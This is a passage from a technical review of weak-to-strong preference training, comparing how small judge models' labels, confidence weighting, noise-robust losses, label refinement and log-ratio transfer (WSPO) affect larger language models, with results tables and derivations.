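| Qwen2.5, 1.5B–14B | 67.3% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 58.7% |

Weak labels did better than human labels in eight of the 16 comparisons behind these averages. On chat they matched human labels, as in the original experiments, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy gave a similar result. On summaries, human labels did better for OPT policies of all four sizes, and preference training on weak labels gave no improvement on average. Tao and Li had found the reverse with the same judge, policies and dataset. Each figure comes from one training run, and results often varied by 2 to 4 points between thirds of the test set, so most of the individual differences mean little, but the consistent result across all four OPT sizes is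 stronger evidence.

In the chat results, it is puzzling that the Qwen judge's labels worked as well as human labels despite barely agreeing with them. The judge agreed with human labels on only 52.6% of pairs. OPT-125M agreed on 52.1% in this replication, compared with 60.6% in the original. Yet the 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy beat its fine-tuned version on 81.4% of prompts after training on the judge's labels, and on 78.8% after training on human labels.

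The judge's errors may again have fallen on close pairs. DPO may also raise this gold model's scores almost regardless of the labels, for example by moving the policy toward a style that the gold model scores highly. Or the 52% may be misleading, because the paper describes the judge in two different ways. In one passage it compares the answers' raw probabilities, which tend to favor short answers, and in another it uses the usual implicit reward. Training a policy on random labels and scoring it in the same way would help separate these explanations.

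The implicit reward may also be a poor way to get labels from a small model. When Afzali and colleagues added a scoring layer to OPT-125M and trained it as an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons, it agreed with people 63.8% of the time, up from 52.1% with the implicit reward, and training took about half as long.

Small judges did much worse when they had to label answers that the policy wrote during training. With the half-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat its fine-tuned version on 56.3% of chat prompts and only 44.1% of summaries. With a ready-made reward model of the same size, the figures were 85.3% and 66.9%, so the judge's size was not the obstacle. Afzali and colleagues blame the judge's training data, because the policy's new answers differed from the older ones in that data.

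### Accuracy or better answers?

Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which reward models trained on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. They argue that accuracy on held-out human labels, which those experiments measured, is a questionable test because human preferences are noisy, and that the quality of the trained model's answers is what ultimately matters.

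There is good reason to think that label accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. Accuracy counts a near-tie as heavily as a choice between a helpful reply and a useless one, and the control experiments show that mistakes on near-ties do little harm. Lee and colleagues provide independent evidence from summarization. Their reward model trained on human labels had 79.3% accuracy and the one trained on a large judge's labels had 74.2%, but human raters liked the resulting policies equally. They also compared two prompts for the judge. The simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), yet raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the other prompt's labels 59% of the time.

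Burns and colleagues' approach also has a strong defense, because random noise in the test labels cancels out of PGR and so cannot explain the low result. Measuring the quality of generated answers has its own weakness. If moderately good labels already improve the policy as much as possible, this measure cannot distinguish them from excellent ones. Most of a base model's improvement may also come from simply learning to answer like an assistant, which needs little judgment from the labeler.

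The 2023 experiments were also meant to provide evidence about people supervising models more capable than themselves. In that situation, the pairs that matter most are those the supervisor cannot judge. A 125-million-parameter model can often distinguish an evasive chat reply from a useful one, so success on HH-RLHF is little evidence about answers whose flaws the judge cannot find.

The two sets of results are compatible, and Tao and Li go too far in calling their conclusions contrary. A student model can remain mediocre at judging close pairs even if training on the same labels improves the answers it writes. But a gap can also remain when generated answers are compared. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained on one weak model's labels recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

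A better test would first check that better labels lead to better scores. Researchers could train copies of the same policy separately on coin-flip labels, a small judge's labels, single human labels and the majority votes of several experts, using questions that small models often get wrong. If the experts' labels produced clearly better answers than the single human labels, a tie between the small judge and the single annotators would be much stronger evidence than it is on HH-RLHF.

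## How should training allow for errors in weak preference labels?

On chat data, the best-supported method is to give less weight to labels where the judge had low confidence. This helps because small judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but it can't remove the mistakes they make with high confidence. On math problems and database queries, preference training on a small judge's labels added little to supervised fine-tuning, even when researchers kept only the most confident labels. The judge's comparisons helped more on these tasks when researchers used them to replace bad training examples.

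### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues published the method in March 2026 as confidence-weighted preference optimization. They train a small judge with the Bradley–Terry loss on some of the human comparisons, usually 30%, and have it label the rest. If $q$ is the judge's probability that the answer it prefers is better, the pair's weight is

$$w=2\left(q-\tfrac12\right)=2q-1,$$

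and the large policy trains on $w$ times the usual DPO loss.

If the judge scores the correct moon answer 2 points above the atmosphere answer, $q$ is 88% and the weight is 0.76. If the margin is 0.2, $q$ is 55% and the weight is 0.10. In one pair from Anthropic's chat data, both replies read "You're welcome." The human annotator still had to choose one, and the judge scored the other higher, so the judge's label got a weight of 0.03. Ordinary DPO would have given that label the same weight as every other.

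At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model and all its implicit rewards are zero, so the weighted loss has the same gradient on each pair as training on the probability $q$. Later, training on a probability of 55% stops changing the policy once it also predicts 55%, but the weighted loss keeps pushing the prediction toward 100% with a tenth of the full weight. Long training could therefore teach the policy a label that was little better than chance.

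The weights are only as reliable as the judge's probabilities. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated, but their argument shows only that it lies between 0 and 1. A calibrated judge would be right on 88% of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 88%. If a judge with 64% accuracy were calibrated, its average weight would be 0.28, so most pairs would have little effect on training. Giving close pairs weights near zero seems to help. When the researchers used $q$ itself, which never falls below 0.5, as the weight, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%.

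### How much the weights add

These scores are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by a gold reward model. The next table gives the weighted policy's lead, in percentage points, over policies trained with ordinary DPO. OPT-125M was the judge for the OPT policies, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was the judge for the Qwen policies.

| Policy | Chat: lead over human labels | Chat: lead over plain weak labels | Summaries: lead over human labels | Summaries: lead over plain weak labels |
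|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B | −1.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 5.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 11.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| OPT, 13B | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 9.9 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 7.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The weighted policy beat the one trained on human labels in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. Every result is a single run, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one comparison. The gains shrink as the Qwen policies grow, and at 14 billion parameters they are too small to distinguish from chance. This is worrying for a method meant to help weak judges train strong models, although the trend is less clear in the OPT results.

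On UltraFeedback, the weighted policies led by about 2 points for both OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the comparison there is with GPT-4's labels rather than human labels. On four sets of Reddit questions, on topics from baking to philosophy, weighting beat plain weak labels by only 0.8 points on average.

The chat scores depend on one gold reward model, but grading with GPT-4 gave a similar result. Across three datasets and three training losses, the weighted policies' win rate was about 4 points higher than that of policies trained on the original labels. The two graders disagreed much more about how good particular policies were. The gold model rated the 13-billion-parameter OPT policy trained on human labels above its starting point on 56.9% of chat prompts, while GPT-4 did so on 43.9%.

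Part of the lead could come from the choice of judge, because the plain weak labels came from a judge trained by DPO, as in Tao and Li's original pipeline, while the weighted labels came from a more accurate Bradley–Terry judge. The comparison with human labels is also uneven, since none of the human-labeled policies were trained with weighted pairs. Much of the benefit of weighting may come from concentrating on clear pairs, which would help with human labels too. Applying the judge's weights to the human-labeled pairs would show whether the small judge supplies better labels or only identifies useful pairs.

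### Weighting or discarding

The idea for the weights came from a simpler experiment, in which Afzali and colleagues kept only the labels with the largest margins and trained on those with ordinary DPO. These are averages over the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data and the two combined:

| Labels used | OPT, 1.3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| All of the judge's | 66.7% | 60.8% |
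| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Discarding 70% of the weak labels raised the score by 3 to 6 points. This is cleaner evidence that confidence is useful, because the same judge made all the labels.

Weighting did better still, averaging 72.3% over both policies, compared with 68.5% for training on the most confident 30%. But more than half of that lead comes from one setting, the Qwen policy trained on helpfulness, where the scores were 70.8% and 58.7%. The baselines also differ between the two experiments. On the combined data, the OPT policy trained on human labels scored 64.4% in the filtering experiment and 71.5% in the weighting experiment, with no explanation for the difference. The policy trained on the top 30% scored 3.3 points above its baseline, and the weighted policy scored 1.6 points below its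 own.

So it is unclear whether weighting produces better policies than a well-chosen cutoff. But weighting is easier to use, because the best cutoff varied between datasets and a developer couldn't find it without a trusted way to grade policies.

### Do 20–30% of the human labels suffice?

Afzali and colleagues report that a judge trained on 30% of the human labels, combined with weighting, beats ordinary DPO trained on all the labels. It did so in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy and 5.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Their claim for 20% of the labels rests on a score of 70.3% against 69.7%, a difference far too small to establish with single runs.

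Training the judge first beat training the policy directly on the same human labels at every split the researchers tried, which is a more useful result for a developer with few labels. However, this approach reduces only the number of human labels needed. The policy still needs the other 70–80% of the answer pairs, and 30% of the combined chat data is about 21,000 human comparisons.

### How accurate are small judges?

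The choice of training method made a large difference to the judges' accuracy. Afzali and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with human labels on pairs it had not trained on:

| Judge | Training | Harmless | Helpful | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | DPO | 55.2% | 54.1% | 50.8% |
| OPT-125M | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 56.3% | 55.4% | 52.1% |
| OPT-125M | Bradley–Terry | 69.1% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
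| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 56.1% | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 57.1% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Bradley–Terry | 65.3% | 63.1% | 63.2% |

A Bradley–Terry judge has a simpler task than a model trained with DPO because it only has to score each answer, while the DPO model must also remain a text generator close to its reference model. Afzali and colleagues also tried a judge that reads both answers together instead of scoring them separately, but policies trained with its weighted labels scored about 3 points lower.

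Tao and Li's OPT-125M judge, also trained by fine-tuning and then DPO, had reached 60.6%. Afzali and colleagues may have compared raw probabilities instead of implicit rewards, which would probably explain more of the gap than the difference in the amount of training data. Tao and Li's judge had more than twice as many human comparisons, but when Afzali and colleagues raised the Bradley–Terry judge's share of the data from 30% to 50%, its accuracy on the combined set rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%. Afzali and colleagues' 2026 experiment also trained the judge for five passes through the data, while Tao and Li's used one.

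If a properly trained and scored DPO judge can reach 60.6% accuracy, the Bradley–Terry loss improves accuracy by about 3 points rather than 12. The two papers filtered and split the data differently, so the 3-point estimate is approximate.

### Correcting for random flips

Another approach leaves the labels' weights equal and changes the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. Their loss combines the DPO loss for the label as recorded with the loss for the opposite label:

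$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recorded}}-e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}.$$

Take a policy whose implicit reward puts the correct moon answer one point ahead. Its DPO loss is 0.313 if the label favors the correct answer and 1.313 if the label favors the atmosphere answer. At a flip rate of 20%, ordinary DPO has an average loss of

$$0.8\times0.313+0.2\times1.313=0.513.$$

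The robust loss is −0.020 for the correct label and 1.647 for the wrong one, and its average is

$$0.8\times(-0.020)+0.2\times1.647=0.313.$$

That is exactly the loss clean labels would have given. But the individual losses are more extreme, so the correction needs more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%.

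An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This form of label smoothing discourages the policy from becoming more certain than the labels justify, but it doesn't recover the loss for clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the robust loss, which matched the result of training on clean labels.

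The correction fails when errors cluster on certain kinds of pairs. Consider the earlier example of labelers who are right 90% of the time on three quarters of pairs and 10% of the time on the rest. Their overall error rate is 30%, so a developer would set $e=0.3$. On the pairs that labelers usually get wrong, the average losses are

$$\text{ordinary: }\;0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{robust: }\;-0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}},$$

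where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ is the loss for a label that favors the better answer. The robust loss pushes the policy toward the worse answer even harder than ordinary DPO does, because it treats the minority of correct labels as the flips.

Weak judges' errors cluster, mostly on close pairs, and the robust loss did not help with them on its own in Afzali and colleagues' experiments. On plain weak labels, switching from DPO to the robust loss changed the average score from 57.9% to 55.5% for OPT-13B and from 74.8% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. With confidence weights, the same switch raised the scores from 60.3% to 62.7% and from 75.6% to 77.3%. One possible reason is that weighting removes many of the errors on close pairs, so the remaining errors are more uniform. However, the researchers set the flip rate to 10%, and their judges disagreed with people far more often.

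Researchers have since proposed many other corrections. *PORT* (2026) sorts them into methods that smooth labels, filter pairs or reweight pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair by optimizing a second objective. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that most of these methods only change how much a label counts, so they cannot correct a wrong label by reversing it.

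Confidence weighting has the same limit. Afzali and colleagues tested it by training a judge with some labels reversed to favor harmful replies, and found that weighting reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. As the share of reversed labels rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% with plain weak labels.

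### Repairing the demonstrations instead

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found that DPO on weak labels added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning. All the supervision in their experiments came from the small model, which wrote the demonstrations (example answers for the large model to imitate) and then judged the large model's answers.

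The experiments covered grade-school math problems (GSM8K), SQL database queries (BIRD), and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca). A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on math and instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on database queries. In a fourth setting, Mistral supervised Llama 3 on math.

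Fine-tuning on the weak demonstrations made the large models more accurate than their supervisors. But they also learned some of the supervisors' errors, and remained much less accurate than the same models fine-tuned on correct demonstrations. The researchers then used DPO to try to close that gap. In each round, they sampled new answers from the policy, had the small judge compare them, and trained on the 15% of comparisons with the most confident labels. Filtering helped here as well. After one round on math, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 36% accuracy with the filter and 32% without it, but further rounds made the model worse.

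Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the large model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the small judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
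4. Replace demonstrations where the judge prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% per round.
5. Fine-tune the original large model from scratch on the edited set, then repeat.

These are the math accuracies with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor and the 7-billion-parameter student:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
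| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO, comparing new answers with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Label refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings. Its advantage seems to come from how it uses the comparisons, because DPO still got worse with much the same comparisons (fourth row of the table).

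Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a conflict over how large the penalty $\beta$ should be. The policy has to change a lot to unlearn the errors in its demonstrations, which requires a light penalty. But with a light penalty and a weak judge, the policy learned the judge's errors and lost accuracy. When the comparisons were based on the correct answers, the conflict disappeared, and lighter penalties gave better results. Label refinement avoids the conflict because the model starts afresh each round, and one mistaken comparison adds only one bad demonstration.

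Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on how often the new answers are better than the old ones. Suppose the new answers would correct a wrong demonstration in 20 cases and replace a right one with an error in 10. A judge that is right 60% of the time accepts 12 corrections and 4 errors, a net gain of 8. With 10 possible corrections and 20 possible errors, the same judge accepts 6 corrections and 8 errors, so the data get worse. When they replaced demonstrations without consulting a judge, performance fell on every task.

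### Why the two results differ

DPO on weak labels helped in experiments by Tao and Li and by Afzali and colleagues, but failed in those by Ye and colleagues. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One difference is where the answers came from. The chat experiments used fixed pairs that resembled the judge's training data, while Ye and colleagues had the judge compare the policy's own new answers. When Afzali and colleagues also had their small judge compare the policy's new answers, it worked badly too, so the two sets of results agree where the set-ups are most alike.

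The tasks also demand different things of the judge. Even a small judge can spot an evasive chat reply, but one that can't solve a math problem may have only superficial cues. Ye and colleagues' study with human workers fits this explanation. For ordinary instructions, workers had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. DPO on these labels improved Llama 3 before leveling off, and label refinement improved it more. One worker had described a "random forest" as an unmapped woodland, and another replaced that with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method, which took much less knowledge to recognize as better than to write.

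The studies also measured gains from different starting points. Tao and Li measured most of theirs from an untrained model. Ye and colleagues started from a model that had already learned the task's format from weak demonstrations, so DPO had to correct actual mistakes. Afzali and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned model, but its demonstrations were the preferred answers in existing chat data rather than the small model's outputs.

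Ye and colleagues' low learning rate may have made DPO look weaker than it is. Their rate was a fifth of Afzali and colleagues' and a fiftieth of the one Tao and Li used on chat. The low rate can't be the whole explanation, because DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were reliable.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under assumptions common in this field, refining weak labels and training on them directly both leave an error that an ideal but impractical method would avoid. In practice, a better judge can remove much of the remaining error. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with reliable comparisons, the refined demonstrations approached, and sometimes exceeded, the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

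## Can the implicit reward of a small aligned model train a larger one?

A small aligned model's implicit reward can train a larger model, at least when the two come from closely related families. Alignment makes some of a model's answers more likely and others less likely, and the change in an answer's likelihood can serve as its score. Zhu and colleagues used these changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to train one with 7 billion, and raised the larger model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 39.7% to 49.6%. They also claim that the larger model amplifies the small one's alignment, but the evidence for this is weaker.

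The small model in these experiments has usually been trained with good supervision. In the main chat experiment, it learned from preferences based on GPT-4's ratings, and in later work on math, it learned from rewards for correct answers. The results therefore show how much of that training a small model can pass on, but they provide less evidence about supervisors who cannot tell which answer is better.

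### From a log-ratio to a training target

Zhu and colleagues call their method weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO). It compares the small model before alignment, $\pi_{\text{small}}$, with the same model afterwards, $\pi_{\text{small}}^{+}$. The score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the log-ratio

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}.$$

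If alignment doubled the answer's probability, $\Delta$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. By the algebra used to derive DPO, $\beta\Delta$ is the reward for which the aligned small model is the best policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty in the small model's training.

Now give that reward to the large model, with a KL penalty of its own, $\lambda$. Putting $\beta\Delta$ into the formula for the best policy gives

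$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z'(x)}\,\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{large}}$ is the large model before training and $Z'(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\gamma$ turns this into

$$\gamma\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}=\Delta(x,y)-\gamma\log Z'(x).$$

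WSPO drops the last term and trains the large policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the two sides match, using the squared difference divided by the answer's length in tokens, $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}-\Delta(x,y)\right)^2.$$

Suppose the log-ratio of the correct moon answer, A, is 1.5 higher than that of B. At $\gamma=1$, the target multiplies the large model's odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. At $\gamma=0.5$, the factor is $e^{3}$, or about 20. At $\gamma=0.1$, the value in Zhu and colleagues' main chat experiments, the factor is about 3.3 million.

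Dropping $Z'$ can make the large model learn the wrong probabilities. This normalizing term cancels when DPO compares two answers, but not in WSPO, which trains on one answer at a time. Suppose the two moon answers are the only ones possible, both models start by writing each half the time, and alignment raises the small model's share of A to 82%. At $\gamma=1$, the large model's targets are 82% and 18%. At $\gamma=0.5$, they are 134% and 7%, which no policy can match. Dividing both by their sum, 1.40, gives the correct policy, which writes A 95% of the time. Without that division, training on A alone pushes its probability toward 100%, while training equally on both answers settles it near 93.5%.

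A real model has far more possible answers, so it can usually reach the target for the answer in the dataset by taking probability from answers outside the dataset. When $Z'$ is above 1, the effect resembles some extra supervised fine-tuning on the dataset. Zhu and colleagues argue that $Z'$ will be close to 1 because the trained policy's probabilities must sum to one. But $Z'$ depends only on $\gamma$ and three fixed models, so training the policy cannot change it. Matching the difference between two answers' log-ratios would cancel the $Z'$ term but would require two answers per prompt.

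### What a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed on

The first test was a toy task in which summaries of news articles earned full reward if they were 20 to 30 tokens long and a penalty otherwise. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on this reward with reinforcement learning, then used its log-ratios to train Qwen2-7B. The larger model kept to the length range about as well as a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning. This reward doesn't measure accuracy, however. In one example in the paper, both 7B models earned full reward for summaries that added an event missing from the article, a burning car in one and a damaged police helicopter in the other.

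The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The 1.5B and 7B models were first fine-tuned to imitate the preferred answers, and the 1.5B model was then trained with DPO. GPT-4o mini compared each 7B model's replies with the preferred answers in the test set. The 7B model that was only fine-tuned won 38.8% of the time, the one trained with DPO won 57.8%, and the one trained with WSPO won 61.8%. The last two figures have margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so WSPO's lead over DPO is uncertain, although a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, found about the same gap.

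The most striking results come from UltraFeedback, with Arena-Hard as the test. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and a model's score is its win rate against an early version of GPT-4, here with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Large model | Small model, before and after DPO | Large model, before | Large model, DPO | Large model, WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 2.4% → 4.0% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
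| Qwen2-7B base, fine-tuned on chat | 0.9% → 2.6% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.6% → 11.2% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 57.2% |

The small models here were Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, WSPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 28.3% to 48.3%. Corrected for length, it rose from 30.7% to 47.0%, so longer answers explain only a small part of the gain. The score on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, rose only slightly, from 7.19 to 7.33. Training left the model's knowledge largely intact. Its average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by about a point, mostly because it did better on questions that invite common misconceptions.

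These gains could have come from the large model simply imitating good answers, since WSPO trained on the preferred half of each pair. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained on the rejected answers instead. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, compared with 45.2% after training on the preferred answers. Training on the rejected answers thus produced more than half of the gain, though the choice of data clearly matters.

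Even the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was a useful teacher. DPO did not improve its own performance, but its log-ratios raised the 7B model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. By contrast, the whole change from the 1.5B base model to its instruction-tuned version hardly helped the 7B base model, which went from 7.7% to 9.3%, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model needs good supervised fine-tuning before this kind of alignment. The toy task worked even though it also started from base models, presumably because writing a short summary takes little new knowledge.

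WSPO is fast once the small model is ready. On eight H100 processors, training the 7B model took 54 minutes, compared with 95 to 120 hours for reinforcement learning with a 1.5B reward model.

### Does the large model amplify alignment?

Zhu and colleagues base the amplification claim on comparisons like the one in the table's first row, where the small model gained 1.6 points and the large one 9.9. But a one-point gain raises the odds of winning proportionally more when the win rate is low. The small model's odds rose by 69% and the large model's by 49%, so by that measure the large model gained less. The small model's gain is also uncertain, since it amounts to roughly 8 extra wins in 500, with a standard error of about 5 or 6 wins.

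The other two rows fit the claim better. For the models that started from base versions, the small model's odds rose about threefold and the large model's about sevenfold. In the Llama pair, surprisingly, DPO lowered the small model's score, but its log-ratios still improved the large model. DPO may shift a small model's probabilities toward better style or relevance without making the model capable enough to win more often against GPT-4. Its benchmark score would then be a poor measure of how useful its log-ratios are for training a larger model.

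Some of the amplification comes from $\gamma$. Setting it to 0.1 makes the target ten times the small model's log-ratio. If alignment doubled an answer's probability in the small model, the target raises it about a thousandfold in the large one, before normalization. The target therefore extrapolates from the small model's change, moving the large model in the same direction but much further. Zhu and colleagues tested this without a weak model by using the log-ratios of a 7B model before and after its own DPO training to train the original 7B model again. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, DPO had raised the model's score from 4.7% to 11.2%. Retraining gave 10.9% at $\gamma=1$, 14.9% at $\gamma=0.5$ and 15.3% at $\gamma=0.1$.

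Extrapolation added about 4 points when the large model learned from itself. The 1.5B model's log-ratios raised the same 7B model to 27.7%, so something about the small model's signal added another 12 points. Perhaps a large model fits the peculiarities of UltraFeedback more closely during DPO, while a small one captures only the broad preferences. Or the small model's log-ratios may have been larger to begin with, if its DPO run used a lighter penalty. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the transfer amplifies alignment.

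The effect can disappear with less extrapolation. In another experiment, they aligned Llama 3.2 1B with SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, and set $\gamma$ to 0.5. The small model gained 3.2 points on Arena-Hard, while the 3B and 8B models trained on its log-ratios gained 1.6 and 2.3.

The comparison with DPO also overstates WSPO's advantage. DPO lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score at all six penalties that Zhu and colleagues tried, to between 35.7% and 39.3%. They suspect that the model had already been trained on UltraFeedback, or that training on it damaged the developers' more careful alignment. Direct preference training can do much better. In their appendix, SimPO raised Llama 3 8B's score from 38.9% to 52.2%, a larger gain than WSPO's headline result. But on Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO lowered the score from 50.3% to between 0% and 3.5%, depending on the settings. The evidence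 suggests that WSPO is easier to tune, but it doesn't establish that a small model's signal is better than well-run training on the preferences.

All of these scores come from language-model judges. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to result from a quirk of one judge. Both could still share a bias toward certain formats or tones, and extrapolation would exaggerate any of these that the small model had learned. Human ratings would help determine whether such a bias affected the scores.

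### Writing data and choosing tokens

The same log-ratio can shape the training data instead of setting a target. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a small model writes answers token by token, favoring tokens that alignment made more likely. The large model learns to imitate these answers, then goes through DPO with the small model's answer as the preferred one and the large model's own answer as the rejected one. This method beat other weak-to-strong methods on chat benchmarks when 3B models were used to train 7B and 8B models. But it assumes that the small model's answer is always better. If the large model had already explained the moon illusion well, DPO would still train it away from that explanation.

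*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small model only to choose which tokens the larger policy trains on. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a small model trained by DPO also gives each token a score. The method keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. Training then makes the first group more likely under the larger policy and the second less likely.

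The label for which answer is better still comes from the dataset. A small model that had learned the atmosphere story could not reverse the label on the moon answers, but it could direct the training toward unimportant words.

Llama 2 Chat 13B rose from 12.0% to 15.5% on Arena-Hard when trained only on tokens chosen by a 1.1-billion-parameter model. DPO on all tokens reached 13.5%, and SimPO reached 14.7%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but selective training had the highest Arena-Hard score for all five policies that Yang and colleagues tried. It did less well on math and code, perhaps because leaving out tokens breaks up a chain of reasoning.

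The size of the model choosing the tokens mattered more here than the size of the judge had in Tao and Li's experiments. When a 410-million-parameter model chose tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the policy reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 13.0%, about the same as with DPO on all tokens. Using a 1.4-billion-parameter model instead raised the win rate by nearly 2 points. With a 70-million-parameter model, the policy reached only 5.7%, barely above its starting 5.0%.

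Token selection may also make poor data safer to use. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on Anthropic's older chat data, DPO lowered its Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6%, while selective training raised it to 13.6%. Both changes are about the size of the sampling error, but all four methods that trained on every token lowered the score.

A log-ratio can steer a larger model without training it, by adjusting the model's output during generation. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) does this for flow models, which generate outputs by gradually transforming noise.

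### Scoring the student's own answers

WSPO scores a fixed set of answers, many of which the large model would never write. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (July 2026) instead applied the log-ratio to the large model's own answers. They trained their small model with reinforcement learning on math problems whose answers a program can check. Training a large model this way takes a lot of compute because the model has to write a great many solutions.

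Ordinary on-policy distillation has the student write a solution and trains it to match a teacher's next-token probabilities at each step. That works badly when the teacher is weaker. A 7B model that solved 56.7% of problems fell to about 50% when it imitated a 1.5B teacher that solved 51.3%. Direct on-policy distillation discards the teacher's overall preferences and keeps only what reinforcement learning changed. In its ideal form it maximizes

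$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Delta(x,y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{large}}\big).$$

The best policy is the same as WSPO's, with $\alpha$ in the place of $\gamma$. In practice the method works one token at a time:

1. The student writes a solution of up to about 2,000 tokens.
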